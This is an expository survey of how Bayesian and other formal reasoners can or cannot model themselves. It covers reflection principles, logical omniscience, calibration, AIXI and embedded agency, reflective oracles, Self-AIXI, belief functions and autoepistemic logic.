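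For computable patterns, the Solomonoff prior removes the problem of missing hypotheses. However, no computer can calculate the prior exactly, so a reasoner using it is not among its own hypotheses. The prior also depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The standard answers are that computable approximations exist and that the effect of the language fades, because different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. Neth (2022) shows in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these answers conflict, because different approximations do not always converge. A real machine has to use an approximation, so its designer's choice of language could have a lasting effect on its opinions that updating would not correct.

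### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

A different reply accepts that the hypothesis space is limited but denies that the reasoner's own probabilities must stay outside it. A reasoner can have a probability for the statement "Tomorrow my probability of rain will be 0.8". Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that such probabilities should obey a reflection principle:

$$P_0(A \mid P_t(A) = q) = q$$

Under the reflection principle, a reasoner's current probability for $A$, given that its probability for $A$ at a later time $t$ will be $q$, should be $q$. It follows that its current probability must equal the average of the probabilities it might have later, weighted by how likely it now thinks each is. Spohn (2023) calls reflection the basic principle of "Bayesian auto-epistemology", the study of what a reasoner should believe about its own beliefs.

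van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a more general version that also covers vague opinions: a present opinion must lie within the range of opinions one foresees possibly having later. He imagines a weather forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain in the evening, although under his own procedures every possible overnight report would lead him to announce less than 20 per cent in the morning. The evening forecast is then plainly not his best estimate. Van Fraassen had earlier relied on arguments about betting, in which someone whose values will change predictably accepts a series of trades that is sure to lose. He came to think that they rest on an over-simple theory of decisions and kept them only as illustrations.

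The reflection principle is closely connected to Bayes' rule. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) points out that a gambler's conditional probabilities are prices set today, and that coherent betting alone does not compel the gambler to adopt them tomorrow. Bayes' rule for changing beliefs therefore needs a separate justification, and reflection is one candidate. Metodiev, Marsman and Waldorp (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, offer another, based on the idea that redundant information should not change a rational belief.

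Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves that a change from a prior to a set of possible posteriors can be represented as conditioning if and only if a general form of reflection links the two. So even someone who changes their mind on a hunch may count as a Bayesian in a suitably enriched model. This broadens what Bayesians can describe, but a theorist can construct the enriched model after the change of mind, which does not give the reasoner the missing hypothesis beforehand.

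Obeying reflection also doesn't help a reasoner detect that its framework is wrong. The reasoner with two coin hypotheses obeys it. After one head, its probability for the 0.6 hypothesis is 0.6. It assigns probability 0.52 to heads on the next flip, which would raise that figure to about 0.69, and 0.48 to tails, which would lower it to 0.5. The weighted average is 0.6, as reflection requires, and the same holds at every later flip while the reasoner keeps missing the pattern.

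A sensible reasoner should sometimes violate the reflection principle. Ulysses expects that when he hears the Sirens he will think it wise to steer towards them. Under the principle, he should defer to that opinion now, but instead he has himself tied to the mast. Spohn notes that the principle is now well known to hold only under restrictions. A Bayesian reasoner could make the same judgement as Ulysses, provided its hypothesis space includes the effect of the song. It would give a low probability to "steering towards the Sirens is safe", even supposing that it will later believe this. So Bayesian reasoners can criticise a foreseen change in their own beliefs, contrary to the broadest form of the common view, but they do so using their present probabilities, which they take for granted.

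Weisberg (2007), in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, argues that neither reflection nor Bayesian updating entails the other, and that attempts to connect them depend on poor assumptions about introspective access. For example, a reasoner that always follows Bayes' rule but isn't sure that it does would have little reason to treat its future opinions as the product of good updating. Reflection assumes self-knowledge, so it can't explain how a reasoner acquires it.

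The reflection principle can also apply to a single moment. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) develops a formal theory in which a probability function can apply to statements about itself, and discusses this version of the principle, under which my probability for rain should be 0.7 given that my current probability for rain is 0.7. A reasoner that knows its own present probabilities and obeys this rule can have beliefs about them, but it cannot believe that one of them is too high.

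### Learning by thinking

The argument from fixed priors assumes that reasoners learn only from observations, but people also learn by working things out. Someone unsure whether 8,051 is prime may find out by noticing that it is 83 times 97, without observing anything new about the world.

An ideal Bayesian reasoner never discovers a bad assumption by working out its consequences. The laws of probability require it to give every logical truth probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0, so it must reject "8,051 is prime" from the start. This requirement, called logical omniscience, extends to all the consequences of its beliefs, so the reasoner already knows if two of its assumptions conflict, even in some remote way. No physical machine can meet this standard, and working out consequences is an important way for a real machine to find bad assumptions.

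Richard Ngo's essay *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024) describes two departures from the Bayesian ideal that allow this kind of learning. Logical induction lets a reasoner's probabilities be inconsistent for a while and become consistent in the limit. Radical probabilism keeps probabilities consistent at each moment but lets them change in ways that do not follow Bayes' rule.

Abram Demski's essay *Reflective Bayesianism* (2021) considers when a Bayesian might want to make such a change. Demski distinguishes reasoning by Bayes' rule from endorsing it as the best way to reason. The first can seem to imply the second, because a Bayesian reasoner expects its own probabilities to do better than any other fully stated set. Suppose it gives heads a probability of 0.6 and measures error as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. It expects an error of 0.24 from its own forecast and 0.25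 from a forecast of 0.5.

This comparison works only when the reasoner knows what the other forecast is. The reasoner can prefer a better-informed friend's opinions without knowing what they are. It can also prefer a factorising program's output to its own guess about the factors of 8,051, then run the program and adopt the answer. Demski regards this as a justified change of belief that does not come from Bayes' rule, since the reasoner has gained information by computation alone.

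In another of Demski's examples, a reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that a coin's chance of heads is 1/3 or that it is 2/3, but the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds on the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. After thousands of flips, heads might lead by 50, and the odds would then be about a million billion to one in favour of a false hypothesis. The lead will later reverse, and it will keep reversing forever. The reasoner would do better to stop updating at even odds, and better still to add "fair coin" to its list.

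Demski holds that a reasoner which uses Bayes' rule without endorsing it can recognise that it might switch endlessly between the two biased hypotheses, and so prefer the non-Bayesian change. This seems too generous, because by Doob's result, a reasoner that gives those hypotheses a combined probability of 1 also gives probability 1 to settling on one of them. To take endless switching seriously, it must give some weight to a hypothesis outside its list, which means it must already consider more hypotheses than it uses for updating. The factorising program example avoids this problem because the reasoner only has to believe that the program is reliable.

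A record of past forecasts may be more useful than reflection on the prior. Forecasts are calibrated if events given an 80 per cent probability happen 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Demski suggests that correcting poor calibration is often easier than inventing a new hypothesis. Calibration is easy to correct for the alternating coin, because the next flip is always heads when the reasoner with the hypotheses 0.4 and 0.6 gives heads a probability of 0.5, and always tails when it gives heads 0.52. A simple routine that compared forecasts with results could replace 0.5 with nearly 1 and 0.52 with nearly 0, and so predict almost perfectly without a hypothesis that the coin alternates.

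But the routine has to check the two forecasts separately. If it grouped all forecasts between 0.45 and 0.55, heads would come up half the time and the forecasts would look well calibrated. Demski concedes that good calibration is computationally difficult in general. In a discussion below the essay, a reader objects more broadly that a theory that permits changes outside Bayes' rule needs some account of which changes are improvements. Demski answers that logical induction provides one.

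### Whether the Bayesian ideal is worth approximating

Ngo's *Against strong bayesianism* (2020) argues against the view that Bayesian reasoning defines ideal rationality, a standard that people and machines should aim for even if they must depart from Bayes' rule in practice. Ngo does not object to Bayesian statistics.

Ngo uses the example of Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that consists only of an enormous lookup table. If the table listed the best action for every series of inputs over the next million years, the machine would behave like a perfect intelligence, but studying it would reveal little about thinking because it doesn't think. Ngo thinks studying Solomonoff's ideal reasoner would also reveal little, because it runs every possible program instead of selecting and constructing a few ideas as a thinker would.

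Ngo imagines a dialogue in which Alice tries to follow the Bayesian ideal literally. She proposes to ignore old evidence, because an ideal Bayesian has already absorbed it. She also proposes to consider every sceptical hypothesis, calculate her probabilities to many decimal places, and stop making predictions before seeing results. Bob, who recommended the ideal, tells her each time that this would be silly for someone with limited time and human biases. Ngo concludes that Bob's advice rests on common sense rather than the ideal, and that useful habits such as starting from base rates can be justified without it.

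Readers replied that science makes good use of unattainable limits. One compared Solomonoff's reasoner to the Carnot engine, which nobody can build but good engineers know about, because it sets the maximum efficiency of real engines. Another listed fields that depend on idealised limits, including thermodynamics and the analysis of how fast algorithms run. Ngo agreed that the analysis of algorithms was an interesting case, and that its success had not been obvious in advance. A further comment suggested that each new use of a limit needs evidence that it works, since the matrix multiplication methods fastest in the limit are impractical at ordinary sizes.

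One reader described such evidence from a large company's spelling and grammar checker. Years of piecemeal changes had obscured that the program was essentially multiplying a prior by the weight of the evidence. Once the reader recognised this, it seemed suspicious that two exponents in the formula differed. They differed because some of the test data had also been used for training. Correcting this improved the checker and made the two exponents equal, as the reader thought they should be, though neither was 1, the value in the exact Bayesian formula.

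This story supports the comparison with the Carnot engine, because knowing the ideal helped someone find a fault in a real system. It doesn't answer the objection about missing hypotheses. Another reader pointed out that the Bayesian formalism has no formula for producing new hypotheses. A defender replied that an ideal reasoner gives every hypothesis some probability, so it never misses any. That is true of the ideal reasoner, but a machine with a finite list of hypotheses still needs a way to add new ones.

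In the 2024 essay, Ngo treats Bayesian reasoning as a special case, suited to situations where someone has already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is completely true. Most scientific work consists of constructing models, and even the best are only approximately right. General relativity conflicts with quantum mechanics, but it would be absurd to call it simply false. Ngo proposes degrees of truth for such cases, but admits that nobody has defined them satisfactorily. One respondent argues that they are unnecessary, because a Bayesian can ask how large a model's errors are and treat the meaning of a vague claim as another uncertain quantity. The respondent agrees that Bayesianism by itself offers little help with building models, but sees no reason why a reasoner would have to abandon it to build them.

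## Why a reasoner struggles to include itself in its model of the world

A Bayesian reasoner can have hypotheses about parts of itself, such as whether its camera is broken. It is much harder for it to have hypotheses that describe all of itself, including the calculation it is currently performing. Researchers usually study this difficulty through AIXI, the ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined by combining Solomonoff's prior with a rule for choosing actions.

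### AIXI and its wall

AIXI interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it sends an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, and its aim is to collect as much reward as possible by a final step $m$. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule for choosing the action at step $k$:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

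The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each hypothesis is a program $q$ that runs on a universal computer $U$, takes the agent's actions as input, and outputs observations and rewards. The formula sums over only the programs that reproduce the whole history so far, and gives a program of $\ell(q)$ bits weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. The rest of the formula gives the action with the highest expected total reward over all possible futures, assuming that AIXI will also choose the best action at every later step.

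Suppose only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The shorter program rewards pressing a left button, and the longer one rewards pressing a right button. If only one step remains, AIXI presses left. With more steps to go, it may first do something else to find out which program is right. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring, because actions that reduce its uncertainty lead to higher expected rewards later.

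In the formula, the programs take the agent's actions as inputs and calculate how the environment responds, but none of them calculates what the agent will do. Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen, acts only through the controller, and never has to think about the brain he is using to play. They contrast him with Emmy, whom they call an embedded agent because she lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and her choices are facts about that world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes' separation of mind from matter.

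AIXI also has more computing power than any environment it can model. Its hypotheses are programs, but AIXI, like any reasoner that uses Solomonoff's prior, is uncomputable, so no hypothesis can exactly describe a world that contains it.

### Damage that AIXI cannot foresee

Nate Soares, a critic of AIXI, illustrated the consequences with a game about a box of ten prizes. Each agent may take one prize, or it could get all ten by cracking the box open, which takes an enormous calculation. But the box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent heats up. Soares argued that AIXI could not account for this heat because it has no concept of its own thinking as a process in hardware that gives off heat.

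Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers this a poor example because a real machine that approximated AIXI could learn from experience that it tends to heat up in such situations. The example becomes stronger if the heat makes the hardware send actions that the agent did not choose. In a simpler version, suggested by Samuel Alexander, a robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. According to Wyeth, AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. It plans its future actions instead of predicting them, so its past misbehaviour does not change what it expects to do next.

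Wyeth and Hutter devised a patch called hardened AIXI, which recalculates at every step which actions it chose in the past. It can then treat any difference between those choices and the actions carried out as something the environment does to its commands. The robot could learn to avoid the radioactive rooms this way, but only if the recalculation itself is undamaged. The patch shrinks the part of the agent that is treated as separate from the environment, but doesn't eliminate it.

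### Size and self-reference

One of the obstacles Demski and Garrabrant describe for embedded agents is that an agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so it cannot store an exact model of that world, let alone of every way the world might be. A fully detailed model would also have to include the agent itself, which cannot fit inside its own memory. Even an agent with a complete description of itself, such as a self-printing program has, might not know what follows from that description. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, yet be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalises the situation by treating the environment as a universal computer that simulates the agent.

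The problem with size means that the true world is missing from a Bayesian reasoner's hypothesis space, but the reasoner still predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis it has. Suppose a forecaster loses $\log_2(1/x)$ bits whenever something happens to which it gave probability $x$. It loses nothing if it gave the outcome a probability of 1, one bit if it gave it a probability of one half, and more if it gave it a lower probability. Over any number of observations, a Bayesian reasoner that gives a hypothesis the prior probability $w$ loses at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits more than that hypothesis does. If $w$ is 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits in total.

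However, this guarantee covers only predictions. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a reasoner whose hypotheses don't include the truth may misidentify causes, in addition to showing the endless swings and poor calibration of the earlier coin examples. The known proofs that AIXI chooses good actions all assume that its hypotheses include the true environment.

The other obstacle is self-reference, which more memory would not overcome. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone drawing a map of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and then build the road so that the map is wrong. More careful surveying would not help, because the map affects where the road goes.

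### An environment that does the opposite

The same trick works against any reasoner that assigns probabilities. Suppose an environment reads the reasoner's probability $p$ that the next bit will be 1, then outputs 1 if $p$ is below one half and 0 otherwise.

| Reasoner's probability of 1 | Next bit | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.32 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 3.32 |

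The reasoner always gives the bit that appears a probability of one half or less, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step. It does best by assigning one half every time, as if it were watching a fair coin. But the environment is a very simple function of the reasoner, so an observer with a copy of the reasoner could run the copy, read off $p$, and predict every bit with certainty.

Logicians call this kind of construction diagonal. It shows that the true environment must be missing from the reasoner's hypothesis space. Suppose the reasoner gave it some positive prior probability $w$. The true hypothesis predicts every bit correctly and loses nothing, so the reasoner could never lose more than $\log_2(1/w)$ bits in total. But after $n$ steps it has lost at least $n$ bits, which means that the probability it gave to the whole sequence is at most $2^{-n}$. Therefore

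$$w \le P(x_1 x_2 \dots x_n) \le 2^{-n} \quad \text{for every } n$$

No positive number satisfies this, so $w$ must be zero. If $w$ were 1/1,024, for example, the reasoner would exceed its limit of 10 bits by the eleventh step. The proof doesn't depend on how large or powerful the reasoner is.

Here the reasoner's prior lacks a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the true process zero probability. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the term in 1993 for players who learn to predict one another.

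Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't work. Suppose the reasoner gives probability 0.9 to a fair coin and 0.1 to "the environment does the opposite of what I expect". If the second hypothesis predicts a 1, then the reasoner's overall probability of a 1 is $p = 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.55$, and the environment will output 0. If it predicts a 0, then $p = 0.45$, and the environment will output 1. The reasoner can write the hypothesis down, but can't consistently assign it a prediction.

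Solomonoff's reasoner also has this problem. Its probabilities are uncomputable, so any environment that reads them exactly is uncomputable too, and the reasoner's prior leaves that environment out. Hutter's exposition *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* therefore limits the predictor's guarantee to environments with computable distributions. A reasoner that could run on a real computer is in a worse position, because a program that does the opposite of whatever it predicts could run on a computer too.

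### Letting AIXI predict its own actions

A direct way to remove AIXI's separation between agent and environment is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, including actions, so that the same programs have to account for both what the agent does and what happens to it. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed that it would fail, but nobody had proved it.

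Joint AIXI's actions may be uncomputable, so the programs in its hypothesis space may be unable to predict them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, and ask whether the agent still learns how its environment responds. In their simplest test, the environment copies the agent, returning 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever the actions are. But Wyeth and Hutter prove that some action sequences prevent joint AIXI from ever becoming reliably confident that the next response will be a copy, although a person would spot the pattern quickly.

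The failure depends on Solomonoff's probabilities adding up to less than 1, which happens because some programs never produce a next output. If joint AIXI rescales the probabilities at each step to add up to 1, it learns every deterministic, computable environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments involving chance, but have not settled the question. They also do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce the sequences that mislead it if it chose its own actions. The simple approach may therefore work better in practice than its reputation suggests, although it lacks AIXI's guarantees.

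### Oracles that randomise

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) addresses the circularity. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer alone. A halting oracle, for example, can determine whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, but not whether a program that uses the oracle will. A reasoner with a halting oracle could therefore model worlds made of ordinary programs, but not a world containing a reasoner like itself.

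A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may use the same oracle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program $M$ outputs 1 greater than $p$?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer and may choose between them at random.

This last provision prevents contradictions. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so a random answer is acceptable. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and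 Fallenstein, 2016) points out that every reflective oracle must answer this question with even odds.

The same device removes the contradiction in the hypothesis that the environment does the opposite of what the reasoner expects, provided the environment can get information about $p$ only from the oracle. The hypothesis can now predict 1 with probability 0.5, which gives $p = 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The reasoner still loses one bit per step, but only because the bits are random, and its forecast of one half is correct.

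The repair works by restricting the environment. An environment that could read $p$ directly and reliably output 0 when $p$ was exactly one half would still defeat the reasoner, because the proof above applies to every Bayesian reasoner. The oracle rules out such an environment because its answers can't be used to determine whether a probability is exactly one half or only very close to it.

Reflective oracles also handle programs that never produce an output, by consistently assigning their missing probability to the possible outputs. This closes the gap that causes problems for joint AIXI. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used such an oracle to define reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include worlds containing agents as powerful as itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agency.

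### A grain of truth for learning players

The oracles also helped with Kalai and Lehrer's original problem of finding a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set. Leike and colleagues illustrate the problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and to defect from then on. The best response to any such belief is another strategy of the same kind, so this set of strategies contains a grain of truth. If the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may lie outside the set.

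Before reflective oracles, only small sets like this were known to work. Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a set that contains every computable strategy as well as the best responses of Bayesian players. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that Leike and colleagues had not fully stated or solved Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, and solved it completely. In a known repeated game, their Bayesian players learn to predict one another and end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

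Learning to predict well does not guarantee acting well. In an unfamiliar world where one mistake could be permanent, a Bayesian agent may avoid a safe action because its prior makes the action look dangerous, and so never learn that it is safe. Leike and colleagues instead use Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the agent explore enough to correct a bad prior.

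These results require all players to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify as a description of people, but they find it more reasonable for a single agent to use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment.

### Why it matters that some oracles are limit-computable

The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no method for constructing one. Leike and colleagues showed that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that get arbitrarily close to the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. Whether a program halts is also limit-computable. One can guess "no" while the program is running and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess will eventually be right and stay right, but as long as it is "no", one cannot be sure that it is final.

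Leike and colleagues' procedure approximates the oracle by building a table of answers. At stage $k$, the table covers the first $k$ questions to a limited precision. The procedure runs each program mentioned in those questions for $k$ steps to check whether the answers are consistent so far, then looks for ways to extend the table.

So reflective oracles are closer to real computers than their definition suggests. A designer could in principle run the approximation for as long as time allows and use its current answers. Wyeth and Hutter note that this result is better than any shown for AIXI itself. But a machine that stops after a fixed number of steps is an ordinary computable reasoner, and an environment containing a copy of it could again do the opposite of what the reasoner predicts.

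### An agent uncertain of its own policy

An agent can also treat its own behaviour as something to learn about. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent called Self-AIXI that has probabilities over possible environments and also over its own policy, the rule that determines its actions. It updates both by Bayes' rule, and each action it takes is evidence about its policy. It chooses according to

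$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $\xi$ is the agent's average over environments, and $\zeta$ is its average over its own possible policies. $Q$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI searches through all its future choices, whereas Self-AIXI optimises only the current one and predicts the rest. Its choice is usually slightly better than what $\zeta$ would have done, $\zeta$ learns from it, and the process repeats.

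Catt and colleagues studied self-prediction for practical reasons. Game-playing programs such as MuZero search ahead for good moves, then train a network to predict the moves that the search found. Self-AIXI goes further and replaces the search entirely with self-prediction. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

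Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, but the proof needs two substantial assumptions. One is that the policies Self-AIXI considers include its true policy, a "grain of truth" about itself. They gave no example of a set of policies that meets this condition, but Wyeth and colleagues later constructed one using a reflective oracle.

The other assumption is roughly that the agent sensibly judges even the actions it doesn't take. Catt and colleagues thought this plausible, but Wyeth objects that it more or less assumes the conclusion, and gives an example of how it can fail. An agent on an island wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose that reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0, and that the agent gives itself only a 40 per cent chance of swimming once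 it has jumped. It then values jumping at 0.4, so it stays put. In fact it would swim, because that would be the better choice once it was in the water, but it never finds this out since it never jumps.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the disputed assumption for a version of Self-AIXI that occasionally acts at random. Such an agent will eventually try something it didn't expect to be able to do and discover that it can. Kim and Lee prove that, given a grain of truth, the agent's performance eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best still achievable from its current position. An agent that a random action has already ruined can therefore meet this standard, because even the best performance still open to it is poor.

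Predicting one's own actions does help with damage. Wyeth describes another variant, self-reflective AIXI, which uses a reflective oracle to predict its actions and observations together. In the robot's place, it could learn that its actions become erratic in certain rooms, expect the same next time, and stay out. Wyeth sees a trade-off, because an agent that assumes it will carry out its plans has no trouble with the swim but cannot foresee its own malfunctions, while one that predicts its own behaviour can foresee them but may distrust itself without good reason. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with a strong enough initial belief in itself behaves near-optimally, but has since marked the theorem as broken. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, take self-prediction further with agents that model themselves and everything else as a single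 "universe".

### An agent that its environment computes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the wall altogether, in two stages. They first let the agent and the environment share storage, so that the environment can alter the agent's memory and program. Then they let the environment perform all the agent's computation. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, the environment may then produce a new agent at every step, with a new program and new hardware to run it on. The value of a history of agents $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_t$ is

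$$V(\pi_{1:t}) = \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_{1:t})\,\big[\gamma_{t+1}\,u(\pi_{1:t+1}) + V(\pi_{1:t+1})\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that the environment will produce agent $\pi_{t+1}$ next, $u$ is the utility of the history up to that point, and $\gamma$ determines how much each time step counts. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest value among programs below a certain length. Without the length limit, the best program might be infinitely long.

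This framework can describe everything that AIXI excludes by separating the agent from its environment. When radiation corrupts the robot's program, the corrupted program is the next agent in the sequence. Learning, upgrades and destruction are also steps from one agent to the next. The agent's thinking takes time because the environment has to carry it out.

The definition is hard to use because it requires knowing $\rho$, which amounts to knowing how the universe works. Orseau and Ring concede that "we greatly lack insight into" it. Demski and Garrabrant object that the definition relies on a sort of superintelligent designer who stands outside the universe and picks the best program to put into it. This designer does the reasoning that a theory of embedded agents ought to explain. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that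 it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) adds that self-reference can cause trouble again when such an agent reasons about its own future versions.

### How far the limit extends

AIXI, as Hutter defined it, cannot represent itself as part of the world. More generally, no Bayesian reasoner can give positive probability to an environment that reads its exact probabilities and always does the opposite of what the reasoner predicts. But neither result prevents a reasoner from having a partial model of itself, so the common view that such machines cannot model themselves at all is too strong. A robot could form hypotheses about its battery, its camera and its tendency to malfunction near radiation, and use them to plan.

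Reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI can represent much more of themselves, but they assume unlimited computation. Demski and Garrabrant consider the defence that nobody intends to run these models, and that theorists often learn about practical systems by studying impractical ones. They accept the general principle, and say that a theory of embedded agents would not need to be runnable either, but they worry that a model with unlimited computation may be too unlike the thing it is supposed to explain. Wyeth reached a similar conclusion about AIXI, which would never need a calculator or a scratchpad and never has to decide what is worth thinking about. An agent inside the world has to make such decisions constantly, and without logical omniscience.

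## What non-Bayesian formal reasoners can know about themselves

Whether a reasoner can examine itself better without Bayes' rule depends on what replaces the rule. The best-known alternatives change how a reasoner expresses uncertainty, which by itself adds little to its self-knowledge.

### Expressing ignorance

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed belief functions in the 1960s and 1970s. These let a reasoner leave some belief uncommitted. Suppose a camera reports that a coin has landed heads. The camera works 80 per cent of the time, and when it is broken its reports mean nothing. The reasoner puts a weight of 0.8 on "heads" and 0.2 on "heads or tails". Its belief in a statement $A$ is the total weight on sets of possibilities that guarantee $A$, and the plausibility of $A$ is the total weight on sets that allow it:

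$$\text{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B) \qquad \text{Pl}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \emptyset} m(B)$$

Heads therefore has belief 0.8 and plausibility 1, while tails has belief 0 and plausibility 0.2. A Bayesian would have to divide the remaining 0.2 between heads and tails. If a second, independent camera that works 70 per cent of the time also reports heads, the chance that both are broken is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so belief in heads rises to 0.94.

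Dempster's rule for combining evidence discards contradictory combinations and scales up whatever remains. Lotfi Zadeh gave an example in which this produces an implausible result. One doctor assigns a patient 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to concussion, and another assigns 0.99 to a brain tumour and 0.01 to concussion. Concussion is the only diagnosis that both allow, so the rule gives it a belief of 1. A person would suspect one of the doctors or the rule, but the reasoner cannot suspect the rule because it has no beliefs about it. Some later versions keep the discarded weight, here 0.9999, as a sign that the list of possibilities may be incomplete. This is a small step towards judging one's own assumptions, but a designer still has to decide how the reasoner should respond.

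Another approach replaces the single prior with a set of priors and updates each of them by Bayes' rule. For example, the earlier reasoner, which thinks a coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, could use a set of priors that give 0.6 a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Its forecast of heads then ranges from 0.42 to 0.58. If the coin strictly alternates, each probability in the set returns to its starting value after every two flips, as it did with the single prior, so the range is the same after a million flips. The range shows that the reasoner cannot tell which hypothesis is right, but it does not show that both are wrong.

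Like a Bayesian, both kinds of reasoner can consider whether a camera is broken. But neither approach adds a way for a reasoner to report its own degrees of belief, or to test or replace the rule that produces them.

### Inferring facts from one's own ignorance

Autoepistemic logic gives a reasoner sentences about its own beliefs. Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, adds an operator $L$ to ordinary logic, read as "I believe that". The sentence $LP$ is true exactly when $P$ is among the reasoner's beliefs. Moore's example is his own reason for thinking that he has no older brother. Nobody had told him so, but he was sure that he would know about a brother if he had one. If $B$ stands for "I have an older brother", the argument is:

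1. $B \rightarrow LB$ (if I had an older brother, I would believe that I had one)
2. $\neg LB$ (I do not believe that I have one)
3. Therefore $\neg B$

The second premise describes the reasoner's own beliefs, but the conclusion is about the reasoner's family. Moore contrasts this with default reasoning, such as guessing that one is an eldest son because most graduates of one's university are. That guess can be wrong even if the generalisation is right, whereas the argument about the brother is valid. If the reasoner did have an older brother, the first premise would be false.

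Moore used the distinction to criticise an earlier logic by Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle. They formalised "most birds can fly" roughly as "any bird can fly if it is consistent to assert that it can". Read literally, this means the reasoner can identify every flightless bird, which is a strong claim about its own knowledge. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński make a similar point about a well-known rival, Raymond Reiter's default logic, in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*.

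An ideal autoepistemic reasoner believes $LP$ whenever it believes $P$, and believes $\neg LP$ whenever it does not, so its reports on its own beliefs are perfect by definition. To justify believing $\neg LP$, it must establish that $P$ doesn't follow from its beliefs, which again requires logical omniscience. Moore's original definition also made it hard to prove that suitable sets of beliefs exist. Moore's *Possible-World Semantics For Autoepistemic Logic* (1984) addresses this problem with a different account of what the sentences mean.

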